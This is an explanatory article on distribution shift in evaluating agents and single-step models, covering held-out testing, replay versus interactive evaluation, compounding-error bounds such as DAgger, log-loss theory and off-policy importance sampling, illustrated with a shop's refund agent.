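# Distribution shift in the evaluation of sequential decision-making systems and single-step models

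## Why a fixed test set suits a single-step model and not an agent

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a machine-learning model and the inputs it receives in use. An image classifier that did well on photographs, for example, may do badly on cartoons. For a model that answers one input at a time, the shift usually comes from an outside change, such as a new hospital, camera or season. A system that acts step by step has a further source of shift, because each action helps determine its next input. Such systems include driving software, robots and language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by sending commands to software tools and reading the results. People usually test a model by counting its right answers on a fixed set of inputs, but the statistical argument for this method does not apply to the steps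 of an agent.

### The held-out test

Machine-learning benchmarks rest on what Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls "one simple trick": split the data into two parts, train on one in any way you like, and rank models on the other. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains why the trick works. Take a finished classifier $f$ and $n$ fresh examples $(x_i, y_i)$ that come independently from one distribution $P$. The test error is the fraction that $f$ gets wrong:

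$$\hat\epsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

The test error estimates $\epsilon(f)$, the probability that $f$ gets a new example from $P$ wrong. It is an average of $n$ independent outcomes, each wrong with probability $\epsilon(f)$, so its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is one percentage point for 2,500 examples. To be 95% confident that the test error is within one point of $\epsilon(f)$ takes about 10,000 examples, or about 18,400 by Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid at any sample size.

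None of this depends on how $f$ works. The examples must be independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about, and nobody may have used them to choose $f$. Developers routinely break the second condition by keeping whichever model scored best on a test set they have used before. The first condition needs care even for plain question-and-answer tests. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the expected score over the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because they must account for which questions happened to be included, so two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

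The inputs in such a test also don't depend on the model. The photographs are the same for every classifier, so researchers can use one collection to test them all.

### How an agent enters its own input distribution

A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Running a policy once on a task, called a rollout, produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots$. The number of steps, $T$, is the horizon. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats an ordinary chatbot answer as the case $T=1$, in which the episode ends after one prompt and one response.

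Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. At step 1 the agent reads a complaint about a broken kettle and asks for the order number. At step 2 the customer replies "41872", but the agent looks up 41827. At step 3 its input is a stranger's order for a garden hose.

Write $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen and done up to the moment it must choose $a_t$. In the notation of Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, lightly adapted, the probability of a whole trajectory under policy $\pi$ is

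$$p_\pi(\tau)=\mu(o_1)\;\pi(a_1\mid h_1)\;P(o_2\mid h_1,a_1)\;\pi(a_2\mid h_2)\;P(o_3\mid h_2,a_2)\cdots\pi(a_T\mid h_T)$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting distribution (which customers write in, and about what) and $P$ is the environment (what the customer and the order system send back). Neither depends on the model. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer version in which the environment has a hidden state that the agent sees only in part, but policy and environment still alternate in the same way.

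The product up to $o_3$, where the agent looks at the hose, has five factors, and two of them, $\pi(a_1\mid h_1)$ and $\pi(a_2\mid h_2)$, come from the agent's own policy. The distribution of inputs at step 3 therefore depends on the model under test. With a horizon of one, the input is drawn from $\mu$ alone, before the model produces any output, so the textbook argument applies. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) link the word "action" to this difference in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, noting that people tend to use it for a program's output when that output changes what the program will perceive later.

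Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, supply the standard notation. They write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has made all the earlier choices, and $d_\pi$ for the average of these over the $T$ steps. This average is the policy's state distribution: how often it meets each situation when it acts for itself. If $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost, between 0 and 1, of what the policy does in state $s$, then the expected cost of a whole run is

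$$J(\pi)=T\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\left[C_\pi(s)\right]$$

To estimate $J(\pi)$, an evaluator needs states from $d_\pi$. In a complex environment nobody can compute that distribution, and the only way to sample from it is to run $\pi$. A file of an expert's past work contains states from the expert's distribution instead.

For a language-model agent, the state includes the text so far. *AgentRL* (2025) defines it as the state of the environment together with the agent's accumulated context. The misread number affects both, because the order system has the wrong record open and the digits 41827 remain in the conversation, where the agent may copy them again at step 5.

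Suppose the shop tests its agent on 10,000 third steps from the files of human staff who never misread an order number. The agent gets all of them right, and the error bar is about a point wide. In use, it misreads the number in 2% of runs and refunds the hose each time it does. The test would still measure a zero error rate at step 3, even with ten million recorded steps. A test on recorded second steps would catch the misreading. But the shop can only learn whether the agent notices the hose and asks again by testing it on a history that contains the wrong order. How fast mistakes accumulate over a long task depends on whether it does.

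### Three sources of shift

The source of shift specific to agents is the policy's own actions. If the agent replaces the human staff while $\mu$ and $P$ stay the same, the histories from step 2 onward change in frequency. Liu and colleagues point out that the environment's factors cancel in the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two policies, so the difference comes entirely from the policy terms. In the refund case this is covariate shift, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the correct response to each input stays the same. If a hose appears where there should be a kettle, the correct response is to check the number, whether a person or the agent typed it.

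A change in the starting conditions or the environment would cause trouble even for a policy that made no mistakes. For example, the shop might open in a country where order numbers contain letters, or replace its order software. Then $\mu$ or $P$ has changed, and the correct response may change too. If the new country allows 14 days for a refund instead of 30, the same message now needs a different answer. The textbook calls this last kind of change concept shift.

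Other people and systems also react to the agent. Formally, the customer belongs to $P$, along with the database, but a customer who hears about a garden hose may get confused or annoyed, or say yes just to end the conversation. An evaluator can sample such reactions by putting a responsive customer in the test. It is harder to sample what customers do once they have learned how the agent behaves. The textbook gives the example of a lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants learn to wear Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy. Deployment has changed the environment, and a test before release can include that change only by guessing at it. The lender's model makes one decision per applicant, so this source of shift does not need a long horizon.

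Experimenters can switch on the sources of shift separately. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, distinguishes how other road users behave from how the test car's camera view is produced. The view depends on what the car does, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths regardless. If the car drifts out of its lane, its view changes, but no other vehicle brakes for it. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) disturb trained agents by altering the screen image in Atari games or replacing members of a cooperating team, then compare these runs with undisturbed ones. In a deterministic simulator with fixed random seeds, the undisturbed run shows what would have happened without the disturbance, and this comparison is impossible in the real world.

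### Replay and interactive evaluation

Replay evaluation scores a system on situations recorded from someone else's behaviour, whereas interactive evaluation scores it while its own actions determine what it sees next. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn dialogue, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a static test as a fixed set of pairs $(h_t, y_t)$, each a history and a target. In an interactive test, the next input comes from $P(\cdot\mid h_t, r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the model's latest reply. A test with several turns can still be static. Li and colleagues class MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues, and its family as largely static because the second question is the same whatever the model replied to the first.

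Fields use different terms for these two kinds of evaluation. Driving researchers call them open-loop and closed-loop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains open-loop evaluation as scoring under the expert's state distribution and closed-loop evaluation as scoring under the policy's own. An open-loop score therefore cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction between road users or recovery from a mistake, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. *MobiBench* (2025), which tests agents that operate phone apps, has "offline static" and "online runtime" benchmarks. In text generation, replay is usually called teacher-forced evaluation, in which the evaluator supplies the correct preceding words and scores only the next one.

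Some papers use "open-loop" in a different sense. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), it describes an agent that makes its whole plan from the first observation and ignores all later ones. Such an agent can still be tested interactively, because the term describes the agent and not the test. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) applies "open-loop" and "closed-loop" to world models, which are learned simulators. Open-loop there means that the simulator predicts from a true history, and closed-loop means that a policy acts on histories the simulator itself has generated. The test then evaluates the simulator, which stands in for $P$, and the policy is only used to help test it.

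Some tests fall in between. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) proposes a "semi-online" test for phone agents. As long as the agent's action matches the reference action, the test keeps the agent's own reasoning in the history; where the two differ, it uses the reference instead. This brings the history closer to what it would be in real use, but only while the agent's actions match the reference. The refund agent would lose a point at step 2 but still see the kettle on its screen at step 3.

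Replay has another defect, unrelated to shift. It usually compares the agent with a single recorded action, but *MobiBench* counts an average of 2.95 valid actions per step in phone tasks, so an agent can lose points for a valid choice. This lowers replay scores, while leaving the agent's own mistakes out of the history tends to raise them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. People still use replay because it needs few resources and because another laboratory can repeat it exactly, which is hard with a live app.

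### Where the contrast is weaker

Single-step models can also fail in use despite a good held-out score if the examples came from the wrong population. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. In another of the textbook's cases, a car's roadside detector worked very well on test images from a game engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. The remedy in such cases is simple to state: collect examples from the population that the model will serve. An agent's developers cannot fully do this in advance, because part of that population does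 not exist until the agent runs.

A text generator is also sequential within a single answer. Ren and colleagues write the probability of a reply as a product over its tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time, each conditional on those before it. A bad early token becomes input for the later ones. For this reason, *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) puts structured prediction, in which a model produces an output piece by piece, in the same class as imitating an expert driver. A fixed list of questions still works if the model writes the whole answer and the evaluator scores the result, because the question is the only external input and the finished answer includes any later errors that bad early tokens caused. Teacher-forced scoring misses those errors, just as replay does for the refund agent.

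Most interactive benchmarks still use a fixed set of questions, tasks or starting states. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to label the design of benchmarks in 14,767 papers that introduced or updated them between January 2022 and August 2026. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share of papers with interactive benchmarks rose from 9.5% to 28.2%. The share with a fixed set stayed at about 95%, and by 2026, 25.1% had both. Wang manually checked whether 100 of the papers belonged in the collection, but did not check their design labels. The rise in interaction would still hold if 5% of those labels were wrong. One of Wang's examples, Asuka-Bench, uses a fixed list of 50 web-development tasks, but the agent revises its work after each round of feedback from a browser, so its trajectory through each task can vary.

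With this arrangement, the held-out argument applies to whole runs instead of steps. If the tasks are drawn independently from $\mu$, the runs are independent draws from $p_\pi$, and their average score estimates expected performance just as it does for a classifier. The sample size is now the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, one run each and a pass-or-fail score, the standard deviation of the average can be as large as seven percentage points, however many thousands of steps the runs contain. Repeating each task reduces the error from random variation within a task, but for a claim about other tasks of the same kind, only adding tasks reduces the rest. When the developers update the model, they can keep the task list but have to do the runs again, because the old trajectories came from a different policy. The benchmark's designers still determine both $\mu$ and $P$, so if every order number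 on the list has five digits, the shop will learn nothing about how the agent performs in the country where order numbers contain letters.

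## How small errors grow over many steps

Suppose the shop's agent disagrees with the human staff on 1% of the steps in their files, and a difficult case takes 100 steps. A mistake loses the agent about one step if it corrects it immediately, or the rest of the run if it never does. Theorists have studied this problem mainly in imitation learning, where a learner trains on records of an expert's actions. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats those records as ordinary inputs with correct answers. Depending on a theorem's assumptions, a small error can stay small however long the run is, grow with the square of the number of steps, or grow exponentially.

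### The quadratic bound

The best-known result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in a state from the expert's own state distribution. A held-out test on the expert's records estimates exactly this number. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

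$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The argument is short, at least for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Start the learner and the expert in the same place, with the same random events in the environment. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states. The chance that they first disagree at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step. The held-out error contains no information about what the learner does next, so assume the worst: it pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding these up gives

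$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t=T^2\epsilon$$

since $\epsilon$ is the average of the $\epsilon_t$. One factor of $T$ counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps lost each time.

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, the entire run, so the bound promises nothing. The expected loss is smaller even if no error is recoverable. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step and never gets back on course, the expected number of steps off course is

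$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37$$

If each error costs only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is about 1 step. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the agent's chance of getting back on course at each step after an error. All five agents in this table have a 1% chance of error at each step while they are on course:

| Chance per step of getting back on course | Expected steps off course, out of 100 |
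|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 |
| 1% | 28.7 |
| 10% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

All five would score the same on the staff's files, because no state in those files follows an error by the agent. The 1% row matches an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite to show that the quadratic bound is tight. There, a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output, and for small $\epsilon$ its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T^2\epsilon$.

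Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that takes recovery into account. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the learner's error rate on the states that it reaches itself. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon_\pi$$

The proof compares runs in which the expert takes over one step earlier each time. Each change alters the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the learned policy and the expert disagree at that step. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound is linear in $T$. If a mistake can raise the cost of every later step, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic.

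A small $u$ is not enough for a developer who has only a held-out error, because the bound also needs $\epsilon_\pi$, the agent's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. In the refund case, $u$ is small because any member of staff could correct a wrong order number in one message. But an agent trained only on flawless files may handle a file with a wrong order number badly, so $\epsilon_\pi$ could still be large.

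### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

To lower $\epsilon_\pi$, the learner needs correct answers for the situations that it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect them:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the record.
2. Run the current policy and save the states it reaches.
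3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the shop, a staff member would read the agent's logs, including the ones about the hose, and write the reply they would have sent. Developers can also let the expert take some of the actions in step 2, because a poor early policy may reach situations that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues found that it often works best to have the expert take actions only in the first round.

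The proof treats training as a repeated game. In round $i$ the learner commits to a policy $\pi_i$ and then suffers the loss $\ell_i(\pi_i)$, its error rate on the states that $\pi_i$ itself reaches. Training on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best in the earlier rounds. For suitable loss functions, the average loss of this strategy approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

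$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0$$

The left side is the average of the policies' error rates, each measured on the states that policy itself visits. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so if the minimum on the right, $\epsilon_N$, is low, at least one policy has a low $\epsilon_\pi$. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, some policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. The growth is linear because the expert's labels now cover the states the learner will visit.

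However, $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy over a wider and often stranger set of states than those in the staff's files, and it may be much higher than the 1% from those files.

DAgger also counts every disagreement equally. In 2014, Ross and Bagnell described a car learning to drive beside a cliff. If it drives straight over the edge, the expert becomes very easy to imitate, because from then on the expert always goes straight. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, runs the learner up to a random moment, tries one action, and hands control to the expert for the rest of the run. The learner then trains on how badly the rest of the run went. This can also fail when the expert is much better than the learner. If only the expert can survive a narrow road between two cliffs, the recorded results will favour that road over a longer one that the learner could have managed.

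*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors and applies a variant, HG-DAgger, in its experiments. An evaluator can also use steps 2 and 3, without retraining anything, to estimate $\epsilon_\pi$ directly from the expert's answers on the policy's own states. The main obstacle is the expert's time. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) adds that for a vehicle or robot, the expert may have to supply split-second controls that don't affect what the machine does, which people find hard.

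### A constant chance of failure at each step

A simpler model ignores states altogether. If a system gets each step right with probability $p$, and the task needs every step to be right, the probability of success after $t$ steps is $p^t$. Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, a benchmark of how exactly neural networks memorise sequences of symbols, give the general version. Let $\epsilon_j$ be the probability of an error at step $j$ when all the earlier steps were right. Then

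$$\Pr(\text{all } t \text{ steps right})=\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-\epsilon_j)$$

If $\epsilon_j$ is the probability of an error at step $j$ given no earlier errors, the probability of completing $t$ steps without an error is always $\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-\epsilon_j)$. This equals $p^t$ when every $\epsilon_j$ equals $1-p$. The probability of success then falls to 50% at $t=\ln 0.5/\ln p$, which is about 69 steps at $p=0.99$ and 693 at $p=0.999$. At these error rates, a tenfold reduction in errors makes this horizon about ten times longer.

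The formula assumes a constant error rate and independent errors, but real tasks vary in difficulty. If half of the shop's cases never cause an error and the other half cause one on 2% of steps, the average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs would be flawless, compared with the 37% that $0.99^{100}$ predicts. If steps get harder as a conversation gets longer, success falls faster than the formula predicts.

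The other assumption is that the system cannot recover. This is true by definition in *ROTE*, which requires an exact copy of a sequence. A refund can still succeed after several mistakes, so $p^t$ is the chance of a flawless run and only a lower bound on the chance of success. Later experiments find that some models' error rates rise after their own mistakes. This doesn't change $p^t$, which includes only steps with no mistake before them, but it lowers the chance of getting back on course and so moves the agent up the table towards 37 lost steps.

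### Three regimes of covariate shift

Practitioners have often found that behavioural cloning works on long tasks, which would hardly ever happen if the quadratic bound described the usual case. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing problems into three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, so with enough data its error rate goes to zero and no errors are left to compound.

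In the hard regime, no available policy matches the expert, so some error is inevitable, and the learner can reach states the expert never visits. Quadratic growth in error is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can go back and ask the expert.

Between these lies what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. No available policy matches the expert, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach, if only rarely. Formally, the learner is at most $C$ times as likely as the expert to be in any given state. The number $C$ is a coverage coefficient, counted over states. The learner's error rate on its own states can then be at most $C\epsilon$, and putting this into the bound with $u$ gives

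$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min\left(TCu\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon\right)$$

With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and $u=1$, a $C$ of 5 limits the loss to 5 steps. If $C$ is 100 or more, the bound again allows a loss on all 100 steps.

A driving policy that receives its own previous action as input can have a low error rate and a large $C$. Human drivers who are braking nearly always continue braking a moment later, so a learner can predict the recorded actions very well by repeating the last one. On the road, if it brakes once by mistake, its next input shows that it was braking, so it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to limited data or a limited policy class, with the remaining error concentrated in states where feedback makes it worse. Other researchers had attributed them to the learner mistaking the causes of the expert's actions. They argue against this explanation because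 the learner in those experiments observes all the relevant variables, so unlimited data covering every situation would fix the problem.

They also found that plain behavioural cloning did very well on the benchmarks then common in imitation-learning papers, which puts those benchmarks in the easy regime. A method may therefore succeed on them without its errors ever compounding.

A held-out error of 1% can occur in both the Goldilocks and the hard regime. The expert's recorded data can't be used to tell which one applies, because $C$ depends on which states the learner visits. A simulator can generate those states without further help from the expert, and Spencer and colleagues use one to train with corrections such as importance weights, which the next section explains.

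### Log loss and whole trajectories

For systems that choose among discrete options, such as words, a newer line of theory is more encouraging. It replaces the count of wrong actions with the log loss, $-\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$, which penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models train on this loss. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues. Suppose that a finite class $\Pi$ of policies contains the expert's, and the learner picks the policy with the lowest log loss on $n$ independent demonstrations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

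$$D_H^2\left(p_{\hat\pi},p_{\pi^*}\right)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, $\int(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$, between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. If each trajectory gets a score between 0 and 1, the learner's expected score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the formula limits this gap to about 0.06 with 95% confidence, regardless of the horizon.

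This does not contradict the quadratic bound. An agent with a 1% error rate departs from the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step runs, so its distribution over trajectories is far from the expert's. Foster and colleagues' result implies that an agent trained under these conditions will not have a 1% error rate if the runs are that long. The log loss of a demonstration, summed over its steps, is the negative log-probability of all its actions, so a longer run contains more evidence against a wrong policy. The result requires a policy class that contains the expert's policy and whose size does not grow with the horizon, as it would if the learner fitted a separate policy for each step.

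A developer can get something from a held-out log loss even without the training guarantee. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the chain rule for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\pi^*}\,\|\,p_{\pi}\right)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{h_t\sim\pi^*}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^*(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\right)\right]$$

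The right side uses only histories from the expert, but the left side compares whole trajectories, including those the learner produces by itself. By Pinsker's inequality, the learner's expected score on a 0-to-1 scale differs from the expert's by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation, this KL divergence is the held-out log loss summed over the run. An agent that gives the expert's action 99% probability at each of 100 steps has a total loss of about 1.0, so its score could be up to 0.71 lower than the expert's. At 99.99% probability, the total loss is 0.01 and the score could be up to 0.07 lower. The loss to report is therefore the total over a run, because the per-step average doesn't account for the number of steps.

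When an expert's responses vary, as when human staff word the same reply differently, part of the held-out loss comes from that variation and would remain even with a perfect model. The developer can't tell from the held-out loss alone how much of it comes from the model's errors.

### When no available model is right

Real model classes may not contain the expert's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues give the examples of a small model trained to imitate a stronger one, and a policy that can't see the whole history the expert relied on. They compare the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert with that of the best model in the class, and call the ratio the approximation factor. For ordinary next-token training with log loss, this factor can grow in proportion to $T$, even with unlimited data. An impractical estimation method can keep it constant. But for every method that minimises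 a sum of per-step losses, including the losses that interactive methods like DAgger use, the factor grows on the order of $T$ in the worst case.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how log loss can select a bad model. The model must generate a sequence of $T$ zeros and ones. In a fraction $1/T$ of cases, which the model can recognise, the right sequence is all ones. In all other cases, each digit is a fair coin toss. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and 1. At $\theta=0$, it gives zero and one equal probability at every step, which is exactly right except in the rare case. Raising $\theta$ to 1 increases the probability of a one to 73% in the rare case, but also slightly biases the digits in all other cases.

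When $T=100$, a rare sequence has a log loss of 69 with $\theta=0$ and 31 with $\theta=1$. This saving of 38, once in a hundred runs, outweighs an extra loss of about 0.12 on each ordinary run, so training chooses $\theta=1$. The squared Hellinger error is then about 0.08, compared with 0.02 for $\theta=0$. At $T=10{,}000$, the errors are about 0.06 for $\theta=1$ and 0.0002 for $\theta=0$. A fresh held-out set would not reveal the problem, because $\theta=1$ would have the lower log loss there too. The errors do not compound, because the digits are independent once the case is known and a mistake on one does not affect later ones.

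Jiang and colleagues then give an efficient algorithm that avoids part of this growth. For a simple family of models with two possible tokens, its approximation factor grows at most as $\sqrt{T}$. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm that must return a model from the class can do better in general. For 10,000 steps, $\sqrt{T}$ growth means a factor of order 100 instead of 10,000.

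Xu and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion because they measure distance differently. In KL divergence over whole trajectories, the approximation factor of log-loss training stays constant as the horizon grows, and only the error from limited data increases, in proportion to $T$. They call the growth that Rohatgi and colleagues found an artefact of the choice of distance. Both theorems are correct. In the coin example, every value of $\theta$ has a KL divergence of at least 0.31 at any horizon, because the rare sequence is so improbable under all of them. Training does find nearly the best model by this measure, but the measure is a poor one if the shop cares about how 99 of its 100 customers fare, though it would be better if the rare case were the dangerous one.

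A lower held-out log loss reliably indicates that one model will perform better than another over a whole run only if the model class contains a model that closely matches the expert in every kind of case, including rare ones.

### Continuous actions

The theory is least favourable for robots and vehicles, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces and steering angles. The quadratic bound counts exact disagreements, and a learner almost never reproduces an angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case in which a learner comes within $1/n$ of the right value after $n$ examples but has an exact-match error rate of 100%. The bound then puts no useful limit on the error, and Foster and colleagues' guarantee fails for a similar reason.

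The guarantee still fails if we measure the size of the error instead. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the learner's error when it acts for itself is at least of order $1.05^T$ times its error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is strongly stable, meaning that if two copies start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the gap between them shrinks exponentially.

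The learner doesn't know how the system responds to commands. It could be either of two systems, each with its own expert, and each expert's behaviour would destabilise the other system. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell which one is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. In simulations of such a system, random or zero commands produced smaller errors than all the learned policies.

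The result covers learners whose policies are smooth, depend only on the current state and add the same random noise everywhere. More complicated policies can avoid it, including those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

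*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices in robotics prevent this growth. If the system is stable, executing long enough chunks of actions without new observations is sufficient, because the system's own dynamics absorb the error before the policy can react badly to it. If the system is unstable but the expert keeps it under control, adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations works instead, because the data then show how the expert corrects small deviations. Unlike DAgger, adding noise does not require querying the expert again for every new policy.

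Action chunking may work because the policy relies less on recent observations, and therefore less on states that its own errors have altered, rather than because it makes fewer decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow as fast as $2^T$, and that a policy which acts at every step but uses an older observation reduces compounding as much as a chunked one.

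Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether the stability condition holds on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. The test disturbed one action, typically by about as much as the trained policy's usual error, and tracked how far the arm then strayed from an undisturbed run. In most states, the effect was too small or too uncertain to classify as growth or shrinkage. In the rest, deviations grew more often than they shrank, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. But the growth was mild. In human demonstrations of three of the tasks, the median rate was between 0.009 and 0.017 per step, enough to enlarge a deviation by 24% to 50% over the 24 steps measured. A factor of 1.05 per step would have more than tripled it. Most of the growth also came early, so these rates can't be extended to hundreds of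 steps.

Error amplification depends on the robot's controller settings as well as its policy. Many robots have a low-level controller, with adjustable stiffness and damping, that turns the policy's target positions into motor forces. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that the bound on the risk of failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by the controller's amplification of errors. A stiff, lightly damped controller can therefore be riskier than another controller despite having a lower validation loss. Developers can measure the amplification by disturbing the robot while it runs, as Goyal did in simulation, but not by collecting more held-out demonstrations.

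## What recorded data can show about a different policy

Suppose the shop has a million logged conversations from its current agent and wants to know how well a new version would do before deploying it to customers. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's performance from data that another policy produced. The quadratic bound assumes the worst case for everything after the first disagreement. A better estimate is possible if the old agent sometimes acted as the new one would, because the logs then show what happened next.

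### Reweighting the logs

Let $\beta$ be the policy that produced the logs and $\pi$ the new policy. Each run gets a score $R(\tau)$ between 0 and 1, and $V(\pi)$ is the new policy's expected score. Multiplying and dividing by $p_\beta(\tau)$ turns an average over the new policy's runs into an average over the old policy's:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\beta}\left[w(\tau)R(\tau)\right]$$

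The weight $w(\tau)$ is the ratio between how often the two policies would produce that run. The environment's factors cancel, so an evaluator can compute it without knowing anything about how customers behave:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid h_t)},\qquad \hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(\tau_i)R(\tau_i)$$

The average on the right is the importance-sampling estimator. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated collections of logs, if the old policy gives some probability to every action that the new one might take (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). Otherwise some runs have $p_\pi>0$ but $p_\beta=0$, and they drop out of the sum.

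For a one-step example, suppose the old agent looks up the order immediately in 20% of cases and asks a question first in 80%. Looking it up immediately succeeds 90% of the time and asking first succeeds 70% of the time, so the success rate in the logs is 74%. The new agent would look up the order immediately in 60% of cases and ask first in 40%. Logs of immediate look-ups get a weight of $0.6/0.2=3$, and logs of asking first get $0.4/0.8=0.5$. The weighted average is $0.2\times3\times0.9+0.8\times0.5\times0.7=0.82$, which is the new agent's true success rate.

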